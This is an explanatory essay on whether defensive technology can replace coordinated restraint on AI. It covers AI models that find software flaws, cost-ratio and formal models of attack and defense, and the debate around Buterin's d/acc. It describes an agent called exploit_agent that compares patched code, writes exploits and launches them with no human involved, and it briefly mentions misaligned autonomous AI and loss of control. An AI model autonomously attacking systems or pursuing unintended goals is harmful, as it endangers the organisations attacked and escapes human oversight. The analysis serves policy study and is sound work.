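# Offense, defense and the spread of AI: whether defensive technology can replace coordinated restraint

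## The question and its terms

The offense-defense balance is the relation between the resources an attacker needs to succeed and those a defender needs to prevent it. Scholars of war developed the idea to explain why states arm, attack or cooperate, and writers on artificial intelligence now use it to debate policy. Some argue that societies can manage dangerous AI by spreading the technology widely and strengthening their defenses against hacking, engineered disease and mass deception. Others reply that some capabilities favor attackers so heavily, or arrive so quickly, that developers and governments must agree to slow them down or withhold them. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI helps attack or defense more, and the answer may differ by domain.

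### A model that finds software flaws

Some mistakes in computer programs let an outsider crash a machine, read its files or take control of it. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and the code that takes advantage of it an exploit. A developer who learns of a vulnerability can repair it, while a criminal can use it to break in. Either way, somebody has to find it first, which used to take rare skill.

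In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that, according to the company, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of these, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search that found it cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs and also produced several dozen other findings. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the flaw after Anthropic reported it.

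Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say make the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. They work for Anthropic, which sells the model, and outsiders could check only a little of what they reported because maintainers had by then fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret.

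By November 2026 both uses were visible elsewhere. Volz and Freedman, in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, reported that the start-up Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that banks, hospitals and government agencies depend on. Oracle, which owns the Java trademark, released a fix on November 17. In the same week Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) highlighted attackers' use of AI, on a page that also promotes the company's AI-based defenses. Google's analysts had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), it compared the code of popular web applications before and after their developers announced a patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it, with no human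 involved.

A software update that repairs a flaw can also help attackers. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the changed lines tend to reveal the flaw. Machines remain vulnerable until their owners install the update. The deployment gap is the difference between a defense existing and its being in place where people need it, and it matters as much to the dispute as the power of the tools.

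Attackers also need less skill than before. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models. More than 40,000 websites use the WordPress add-on that contained it. Otto reported the flaw, but someone else who found it the same way might have sold it.

### The balance as a cost ratio

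Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" the classic work on the subject. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage, because states can then protect themselves without threatening anyone. He also framed the advantage in terms of money, asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack.

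Critics later objected that nobody had settled on a definition of the balance, and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered with a ratio: the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. Without the reference to territory, the same idea covers hacking or disease:

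balance = what the attacker must spend to succeed ÷ what the defender must spend to prevent it

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a criminal group must spend $40,000 to break into a hospital's patient records and the hospital must spend $10,000 to keep it out. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 4. Prevention is cheaper than attack, so the case is called defense-dominant. If both sides get AI and it cuts both costs to a tenth, the ratio is still 4. But suppose the group's cost drops to $4,000 while the hospital's drops only to $8,000, because the hospital has to test every change on machines that run around the clock. The ratio is then 0.5, and the case has become offense-dominant.

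Even when the ratio stays at 4, cutting the cost of an attack from $40,000 to $4,000 allows many more people to afford one. Protection also becomes cheaper, at $1,000, but a hospital that has not yet spent that money has more potential attackers to fear. The ratio does not measure how many attackers there are or how much damage each successful attack does, both of which matter when AI spreads.

"Offense dominant" also has a second meaning. Van Evera thinks that conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he uses the term for periods when conquest is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defense. If the hospital's cost ratio fell from 4 to 2, a writer using his definition and a writer using the ratio could give it opposite labels while agreeing on the facts. Separating the level of the balance from the direction in which it is moving helps avoid this confusion. *The Impact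 of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) does this for hacking. Scholars lean toward thinking that attackers have the edge, though there is no consensus, and the paper leaves that question open and examines only which way AI shifts the balance.

### One attack, one target, one pair of actors

A cost ratio depends on whose costs are compared. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued that it makes sense to discuss the balance only for specific operations with specific goals, between specific adversaries. She wrote that much of hackers' apparent built-in advantage comes from their having simple goals and from poor management by defenders. Stealing data is cheap, but breaking a particular machine remotely takes knowledge of the physical process involved, much of which engineers pass on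 to one another and never write down.

Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plants. According to figures from her longer article, as reported by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, the attackers likely spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. That ratio seems to strongly favor the defense, but Stuxnet got through, so Iran's spending is a doubtful guide to what prevention would have cost. Both sides also seem to have valued the Iranian program at something like $10 billion a year, so it is unlikely that either was watching its costs closely. Slayton therefore prefers to compare the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost. The plain cost ratio is easier to estimate, but it doesn't show whether anyone would be willing to pay for an attack.

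The answer also depends on who counts as the defender. In another invented case, an attacker must spend $20,000 to find and exploit a flaw in a widely used program, and its developer can write a repair for $5,000, so the ratio is 4. But a thousand organizations run the program, and each must spend $500 to test and install the new version. Including their costs, the defenders spend $505,000 and the ratio is about 0.04. For any one of those organizations, which spends $500 against the attacker's $20,000, the ratio is 40. The ratio of 0.04 applies when the attacker would be happy to rob any of the thousand, and the ratio of 40 applies when the attacker wants the files of a single careful company.

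"Biology is offense-dominant" is shorthand for more than one possible claim. It might mean that a lone amateur could start an epidemic for less than a rich city would pay to stop one, or that a state laboratory could defeat a vaccine stockpile. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. The balances between offense and defense in particular cases also don't add up to one overall balance for AI.

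### Who holds the technology, and who attacks

Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to many actors through cheaper training, wide access or published models. Publication spreads capability furthest. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can still choose its customers. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic set up three tiers of access to its models' cyber abilities, for which security professionals must apply.

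Coordinated restraint means agreements or common rules among developers or states to slow, restrict or withhold dangerous AI capabilities. When a company holds back a model on its own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, its restraint is not coordinated, and competitors can still release a similar model the next month.

The attacker may be a person or a machine. Human misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, like the operator of exploit_agent. A misaligned autonomous AI is a system that acts over long periods without step-by-step human direction and pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, classing cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control over an AI system under malfunctions. The distinction matters for any cost ratio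 because a defense may cost a different amount against software than against criminals, who draw salaries and fear prison. In some cases the software may already be running inside the defender's network.

### Three claims about defense and restraint

People who want more investment in defense can mean different things by it. The strongest claim is that defense can replace restraint, so society should let AI spread, put money and talent into protection, and do without agreements to slow or restrict it. One version is Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favor defense, decentralization and democracy. The claim is demanding because it has to hold in every domain where a single failure would be a catastrophe, and for defenses that people have actually installed.

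A second claim is that defense complements restraint, so it doesn't have to win everywhere. Rules cover the capabilities that would be too expensive or too slow to defend against, and defense deals with the rest, including whatever the rules fail to stop. Someone could reject this claim by arguing that defense is enough by itself, that the rules will fail, or that they will keep good tools from the defenders who need them.

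The remaining claim is that restraint gives defenders time to prepare. Carlini and colleagues give this reason for Anthropic's limited release. They expect language models to benefit defenders more than attackers in the end, but they think attackers could gain first if developers are careless about release. They want the owners of important systems to start repairs before similar models become broadly available. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier (in the most advanced models) and its wide availability. Its value depends on its length and on what defenders get done in it.

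These claims are easy to confuse. An editorial, the Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, argued in November 2026 that "defenders appear to have at least a temporary advantage", and cited a Google finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities found in the first half of the year. If the figure is right, someone who believes defense can replace restraint could take it as a sign that defense is coping. But restraint may also have given defenders more time, since Anthropic was keeping its strongest cyber model from the general public in some of those months. We would need to know what happened with models of similar ability that anyone could use to tell these explanations apart.

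The answer also depends on the date. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* expresses hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders". If defenders gained one, defense could replace restraint in software security from then on, even if it could not have done so in 2026.

### What kinds of evidence there are

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* presents simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws. Under their assumptions, more investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern called offensive-then-defensive scaling. Such models can challenge the intuition that more powerful tools must always favor the attacker, but finding where a real conflict lies on this curve requires measurement.

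Historical cases involve real defenders with real budgets. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input until it breaks. When fuzzers were first used at scale, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, yet fuzzers are now a standard part of defense. Past cases can show how long such a reversal took and what it depended on, but there are few of them, and whoever selects them can influence the conclusion.

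Controlled experiments can measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do with AI compared with the same person using other available tools. Otto's six hours don't establish uplift, because nobody knows what he would have found in the same time with a search engine and a manual. Experiments provide that comparison, but they usually simplify the task and use a defender who does not respond.

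Observation of systems in use includes real defenders. It can show how quickly companies install fixes or what share of known flaws criminals exploit, but it seldom isolates AI's effect. Incident reports can prove that something is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Google's analysts learned of exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed to the internet, and operators who don't make that mistake are not counted.

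Researchers can only reason about AI more capable than any yet built, by extrapolating from current systems and arguing from first principles. This reasoning can show which assumptions imply that defenses would hold, and which current findings would also have to apply to more capable systems, but nobody can check the conclusion until such systems exist.

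## The argument that defense can replace restraint, and the general objections

The case for relying on defense usually combines four premises: AI capability will spread whatever governments do, defenders outnumber attackers and gain from the same tools, concentrating AI in a few hands is itself dangerous, and people can build defenses in time. The claims about spread and concentration are reasons to distrust restraint, but they don't show that defense works. If capability spreads regardless and attackers still have the advantage, neither restraint nor defense solves the problem. So the argument depends on what defenders can do and how soon they can do it.

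### Whether capability will spread anyway

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, suggests as a rule of thumb in *d/acc* (2025) that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. He also points to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of roughly state-of-the-art quality for about $6 million. That figure leaves out the research before the final training run, but a rule that identifies dangerous models by training cost would still have missed DeepSeek's model.

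Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about knowledge in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful models. They argue that so many people already know how to build such models that governments could enforce the limits only with drastic measures and unprecedented international cooperation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described theft as another obstacle in a 2024 letter defending open models. He wrote that a model fits on a thumb drive, and he doubted that American companies could keep theirs from foreign spies.

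These are good reasons to think that a capability spreads eventually, but restraint only has to delay it long enough to help, and five years could help a lot. Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, though he thinks such strategies cannot work forever. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen writes that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and lists asbestos, DDT and CFCs as examples. Those products had to be manufactured continually, whereas a model file is very easy to copy, so the comparison fits better before a developer publishes a model than after.

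### Whether numbers favor the defenders

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *TIME* in 2024 that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, smarter and better-behaved ones would take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. In his letter, Zuckerberg argues that if everyone has models of the same generation, governments and large institutions can check small groups of criminals because they can run the models on more computing power. This gives no protection against a hostile state, which also has plenty of computing power. The argument also assumes that defenders are limited by computing power. That may be true of a company searching its code for flaws, but it is less true of a hospital that can't switch off its machines to install a repair.

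Narayanan and Kapoor care more about where the defenses are. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal a password, because the attacker adds the recipient and the malicious link later. Email filters, browsers and operating systems do have that information, so Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses there and expect AI to improve them. One good filter protects everyone who uses the service. Having many defenders is an advantage when they can share a defense like that, but a burden when each has to act separately, as with software updates.

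Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, suggested that the balance also depends on the target. Programmers can change almost anything in software once they know its flaw, so contests between machines may be neutral or favor defense. Nobody can rewrite human bodies in the same way, so an AI that finds a weakness in them may keep its advantage. Buterin replied that people should put protective machines between themselves and the world. Some cryptocurrency wallets, for example, block known scam sites or show users the simulated result of a payment before they approve it. Wiblin thought this made sense for information but was harder to apply to engineered disease, though he allowed that air purification might offer general protection.

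### Concentrated AI as a danger

When Buterin (2023) published *My techno-optimism*, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. He feared that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control an entire country. LeCun has a related worry that if people come to learn about the world through AI assistants, a few American companies could control all of those assistants.

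Buterin values defense partly because he thinks it makes strong rulers less necessary and lets people govern themselves. Where attack is easy, people live with constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power. He cites Switzerland and the hill peoples of Zomia, in upland Southeast Asia, whom mountains shielded from invaders, and contrasts them with the Eurasian steppe. But he chose these few examples himself, and Tokugawa Japan had a rigid military government even though the sea protected it. He also gives modern examples that don't depend on geography. A more secure internet reduces governments' need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and making vaccines faster reduces the need to go after people who spread a disease.

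Still, someone who fears concentration need not want AI to spread, and may prefer restraint that applies to everyone. In 2023 Buterin ran small online polls asking whether people would rather have a single body monopolize highly advanced AI, with a decade's head start, or have AI delayed by ten years for everyone. The proposed monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them, though his respondents were not a representative sample of the public.

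Buterin told 80,000 Hours that pausing superintelligence would probably require something close to global government, which people would then try to seize for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement. He also expects governments to exempt their militaries from any safety law, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI.

Publishing models widely would not guarantee that power stayed spread out, either. Buterin notes that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if improvement speeds up as AI gets better, a small lead grows. Suppose two developers start at 1.1 and 1.0 on some scale of capability. If both double every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. Now suppose instead that each developer's growth rate is proportional to its own capability, and that the one at 1.0 starts out growing by 100%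 a year. Then:

capability after t years = starting capability ÷ (1 − starting capability × t)

After 0.9 years the leader is at 110 and its rival is at 10. The numbers are invented, and real growth would soon hit limits that the formula ignores, but the example shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming. Buterin's experience with Ethereum also makes him doubt that markets keep power dispersed. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people in the community deliberately worked to reduce it.

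### Whether there is time

Buterin bases his optimism about repair on environmental history. He argues that when one generation of technology causes a problem, the next often fixes it, as with London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer. He stresses that this takes deliberate effort and credits the ozone layer's recovery to the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol is an international agreement to phase out harmful chemicals, so it is better evidence for coordinated restraint than for doing without it.

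Each of these repairs also came after years of visible damage, which gave people time to notice the problem and argue about it. If a technology's first serious failure could kill most people, society could not rely on a later generation to fix it.

Buterin says the criticism of his 2023 essay he found most compelling was that defensive technology might solve the problem if strong AI is 50 years away, but the defenses won't be ready if general AI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that. In that case, the critics argue, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he gives some weight to timelines of five, 50 and 500 years. He thinks long-term defensive work is worth doing even if the shortest timeline is right, because anyone who gains extra time needs a way to use it.

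### Who claims that defense can replace restraint

In a world where AI risk is high and superintelligence is perhaps five years off, Buterin would begin with legal liability. He would apply it mainly to the users of AI, but also to the companies that deploy and develop it, and perhaps to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe. Making equipment owners liable would give everyone who owns a computer or laboratory a reason to secure it.

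If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He suggests that makers of industrial AI hardware include a chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody could keep one country's data centers running while shutting down another's. Consumer laptops would be exempt. He calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, and wants people to use the time to build cyber, biological and information defenses.

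He seems to have kept this position in 2026. According to an anonymous repost (energys@Brenda, 2026, *Vitalik*), which is weak evidence by itself, he responded in March to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on AI data centers by saying he would prefer a pause button that could cut computing power by 90–99%.

The idea behind d/acc is also older than the name. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, arguing that people should speed up technologies that reduce the gravest risks and slow down those that increase them. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described how developers could do this. They can add safety features to a risky technology, build defenses against it or replace it with something safer. They can also delay it until the safeguards or alternatives are ready. Buterin calls d/acc a re-branding of this idea with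 more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He says people should discourage technologies that favor offense, and he criticizes supporters of decentralized AI who pay too little attention to defense.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes much closer to the strong claim. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can and that open-source AI should be free to proliferate. To counter criminal misuse, he proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI vigorously for defense, including against hackers and biological attacks. The argument was still going in April 2026, when a16z, the firm he co-founded, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationist movement (e/acc), which celebrates rapid technological progress.

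Narayanan and Kapoor also put resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and adapt, ahead of limits on who may have AI. They would build it through measures such as better security practices and stronger institutions. But they expect AI to change the world over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly, and this would give defenders more time than Buterin's critics expect. They also accept regulation, including rules on how people use AI in risky settings. Their disagreement with advocates of restraint is therefore partly about how fast AI will change the world, and evidence of fast change would weaken their case even if all their arguments about enforcement were right.

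Meta's public position has become more cautious. Zuckerberg strongly promoted open models in 2024, but in a 2025 letter on superintelligence he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.

Investors can fund defensive products, such as air filters or security software, without opposing a treaty. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, opened a program for defensive acceleration, or def/acc, in 2024. It paid founders' living expenses for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Matt Clifford, one of the incubator's co-founders, had also co-led the first international AI Safety Summit.

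### Technologies that defenders can't afford to answer

In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that physicists had found a way to release nuclear energy with a few common materials and no large factories. If anyone could build a bomb at home, the tiny fraction of people who want to cause mass destruction would be enough to bring it about.

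Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing forbidden things, the world can't reliably solve serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

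Anyone who wants defense to replace restraint has to assume that no domain will produce a black ball. Society has learned to live with many technologies, but that doesn't prove the assumption, since one exception would make it false. However, whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on what defenses exist when it arrives. A germ that would devastate a city with no warning system might do much less harm in one that filters its air, so defensive work can keep some technologies from being black balls before anyone invents them.

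Bostrom's remedies are also alarming. To show what effective prevention might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. Buterin cites this scenario as an extreme of centralized control and objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He notes that several governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. This is a strong objection to giving one authority unlimited surveillance powers, but it has less force against narrower measures such as his own pause button, which would monitor industrial hardware rather than people.

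### Strong in one domain, weak in another

In the 2024 interview, Buterin said that one offense-dominant domain need not lead to disaster, because defense-dominant domains can compensate for it. He said this had happened many times, and he thought it was unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors the attacker more now than it did a thousand years ago. The comparison is awkward because he had classed nuclear weapons as favoring offense.

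A strong defense can make up for weak ones when an attacker has to get through all of them in turn. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into a secure computer system and a 50% chance of causing an epidemic once he has the design of a pathogen. If the only copy of the design is on that system, he has to succeed at both, and his chance of causing an epidemic is 0.5%. If he can get the design elsewhere, the strong cyber defense hardly matters. His chance of succeeding in at least one of the two attacks is then 50.5%, almost all of it from the epidemic.

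Strong cyber defense can prevent some of the steps that lead to an outbreak, but it cannot stop a pathogen that is already spreading. In war, a navy can make up for a weak army because both protect the same territory, but computer security does not protect people who are exposed to a pathogen. People have to work out for each kind of attack whether the domains are linked in a way that helps defenders, and for most catastrophic attacks the weakest domain probably matters most.

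### Who builds the defenses, and who pays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, objects that people don't build defenses by default, even when they could. Buterin himself gave some evidence for this. In the 2024 interview he complained that nearly everyone who thinks about the subject agrees that rooms should have air filtering or germ-killing ultraviolet light, yet hardly anyone was installing them. He estimated that many such measures could be carried out without coercion and with at most $5 billion of government money.

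Nielsen points out that safety and security are often public goods that markets undersupply. Economists' standard explanation is that people benefit from a public good whether or not they paid for it, so each person is tempted to let somebody else pay. Nielsen also points out that Buterin's 2023 essay says profit alone won't produce the right technologies but doesn't specify what should change. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) treats supplying enough safety as a recurring problem with powerful technologies, and its examples include climate change, genetic engineering and AI.

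Buterin took up the problem in 2025. He agrees that it is hard, especially for d/acc, because avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary ways of making money. One mechanism he has worked on is quadratic funding, which multiplies small donations from many people. In its basic form:

project's total = (sum of the square roots of the donations)²

If a hundred people give $1 each, their project gets $10,000, most of it from a matching fund, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives only that $100. He reports that in practice this tends to become a popularity contest, in which highly visible projects get money and obscure software that others depend on gets none. This is bad for defenses that mostly work in the background.

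His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. People answer such questions better than broad ones about value to humanity. AI models then fill in the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the mechanism favors the models that best match the jurors' answers. This doesn't show that the money would be anywhere near enough to protect a country's hospitals. Buterin conceded to 80,000 Hours that good slogans must also be "backed by teeth of some kind".

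Restraint is a public good too. Every country benefits if dangerous AI arrives later, and each may hope that the others will do the slowing down. Buterin makes this point when he says that whoever cheats most will get ahead. But a limit on AI hardware needs the cooperation of a small number of governments and manufacturers, while good defense needs action from millions of building owners, software companies and hospital managers. Liability rules and building codes could push them to act, but governments would have to write and enforce these, so relying on defense would not avoid the politics of regulation.

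### The factual premises

For defense to replace restraint, most of the following would have to be true in every domain that could produce a catastrophe:

- Once attackers and defenders have the same AI, the cost of preventing an attack falls at least as fast as the cost of carrying one out.
- Defenders install their protections widely enough, and someone pays.
- This happens before the matching attack becomes cheap, or the damage in the meantime is bearable.
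- No single attack that a small group can afford is beyond any defense that society can afford.
- Strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another, or no domain is badly weak.
- Defenses built against criminals and hostile states also work against AI systems that pursue goals of their own.
- Restraint would buy little useful time, or would concentrate power so much that the time isn't worth it.

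## What formal models predict

Even if AI made every attacker and defender twice as capable, the balance between them could still change. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explained why in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, whose models favor attackers at first and defenders later. This pattern supports the hope that spreading AI will eventually favor defense, but only where a defender can find and close nearly all the weak points.

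### Success as a function of effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a contest success function, a kind of formula that economists use to study conflict. It gives the success an attacker can expect from the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D:

expected success = F(A, D)

Success might mean territory taken or files stolen, and investment might mean dollars, tanks or hours of work. The formula can show how the balance changes as both sides invest more, which a single cost ratio can't. Suppose an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million. A fixed ratio of 3 to 1 implies that the attacker would need $6 million to beat $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason why that should always hold. For example, a country that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection, because invaders go around it. If it spends twice as much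 and completes the wall, it gets much more than twice the protection.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border. France did not extend them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. They think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

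### Armies on a border

In the invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses its forces at a few points. Defenders have the advantage in a direct fight, so the attacker must outnumber them at a point to break through. A traditional military rule of thumb puts the necessary ratio at 3 to 1. The number of troops that can usefully fight in one place is also limited.

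Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a case with ten possible points of attack and a limit of one unit of force per point, where each unit of defense stops two units of attack. The defender spreads its force evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, loses 0.2 units to the 0.1 defending it, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, the attacker strikes two points and gets 1.2 units through. The result is again 1.2 with three units each, and it falls to 0.8 with four. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the largest force the attacker can send there, so nothing gets through.

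This pattern is called offensive-then-defensive scaling. The calculation assumes that all points are equally easy to defend, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle and that each side's losses rise in proportion to the size of the opposing force. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. It also appears in a much more complex model of ground combat that Stephen Biddle and colleagues published in 1991.

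### Finding flaws in software

For software, the set of undiscovered flaws takes the place of the border. An attacker benefits from finding a flaw that the defender has missed, called a zero-day. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model, each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other, and the number it finds grows in proportion to its effort until it has found them all. No new flaws are added, and the attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender finds it.

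As an illustration, take a program with 1,000 flaws, of which each side independently finds a share p. The attacker finds 1,000p of them, and the defender has missed a share 1 − p of those:

usable flaws = 1,000 × p × (1 − p)

The table shows the result, along with two less favorable cases for the defender.

| Share each side finds (p) | Every flaw the defender finds gets repaired | Only 60% get repaired | Only 60% get repaired, and the fixes reveal the flaws |
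|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 94 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 350 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 414 | 450 |
| 0.99 | about 10 | 402 | 406 |

When both sides find 10% of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, and 90 of the attacker's 100 discoveries remain usable. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued similarly in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders repair, so looking for flaws did defenders little good. The argument is weaker when both sides find most of the flaws, because the defender has then found nearly all the flaws the attacker has.

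Buterin claims that cybersecurity will end up favoring defense, and Carlini and colleagues make a similar forecast. Both predictions correspond to the bottom of the table's second column. Neither covers how long software will spend near the middle of the curve, where better tools on both sides can lead to more successful attacks.

Similar tools could shorten that period. If attackers and defenders use the same AI model, they may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favors the defender. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100 of them. If their discoveries are independent, the defender will have found about 10 of the attacker's 100 flaws, which leaves the attacker 90 to use. If the defender has found 80 of them, the attacker has only 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

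### Finds that nobody repairs

Now suppose that the organizations running the program repair only 60% of the flaws that the defender finds. The attacker can use the rest as if the defender had never found them, so the formula becomes:

usable flaws = 1,000 × p × (1 − 0.6p)

The number of usable flaws now peaks at about 417, when each side finds 83% of the flaws, and falls only to 400 when both sides find everything. In general, the number still usable when both sides find everything is 1,000 times the share of finds that nobody repairs. If organizations repair half of the finds or fewer, the number never falls, and better tools for both sides always help the attacker.

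Buterin's prediction can therefore fail because of the deployment gap, even if AI becomes very good at finding flaws. The 60% repair rate is invented, and real rates vary widely, but finding more flaws cannot make up for a low repair rate. For the prediction to hold, AI would also have to write repairs, test them and get them installed.

In the last column, attackers learn of every flaw the defender finds, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. They can use the 40% of these that nobody repairs, in addition to the flaws that only they found. When each side finds half the flaws, this raises the number of usable flaws from 350 to 450. It makes little difference when both sides find nearly everything, because attackers have then found most of the flaws without help.

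Some models rule out these problems by assumption. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes repeated rounds of attack and defense and assumes that defenders repair each reported flaw by the next round and that the repair never fails later. The paper notes that this is demanding, since a detector can identify a failure that has no effective patch. Proofs based on this assumption cannot show that defenders will meet it.

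### New flaws and a queue of repairs

Programmers keep adding flaws, so the stock of 1,000 is also a simplification. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model a system in which new flaws appear all the time. Defenders need time to discover each one, and it then waits in a queue until someone can patch it. In the meantime attackers gather around it, and each attacker draws in others. The average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before its repair stays finite only if two conditions hold:

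attackers' growth rate < rate at which defenders discover flaws

attackers' growth rate < patching rate − rate at which new flaws appear

In one example, each attacker draws in others at a rate of 0.4 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25. They can patch flaws at a rate of 1 while new ones appear at a rate of 0.8, which leaves spare patching capacity of 0.2. The discovery rate and the spare patching capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate, but the average flaw is still exploited 34 times.

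Cosandal and colleagues then double the effect of AI on each side. Attackers now draw in others at a rate of 0.8 and still leave at 0.25, so their growth rate rises to 0.55. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.2, but discovery reaches only 0.5, which is slower than the attackers' growth. Most flaws would still be exploited a modest number of times, but a few would stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers using them kept growing, so the average number of exploits has no upper limit.

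The alarming result depends on what AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and then leave. If that rate doubles too, their formula gives an average of about 7 exploits, fewer than at the start, because attackers leave sooner and draw in fewer others. If the rate at which new flaws appear also doubles, the average returns to exactly 34, because everything happens twice as fast. They also study a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, and the average stays finite.

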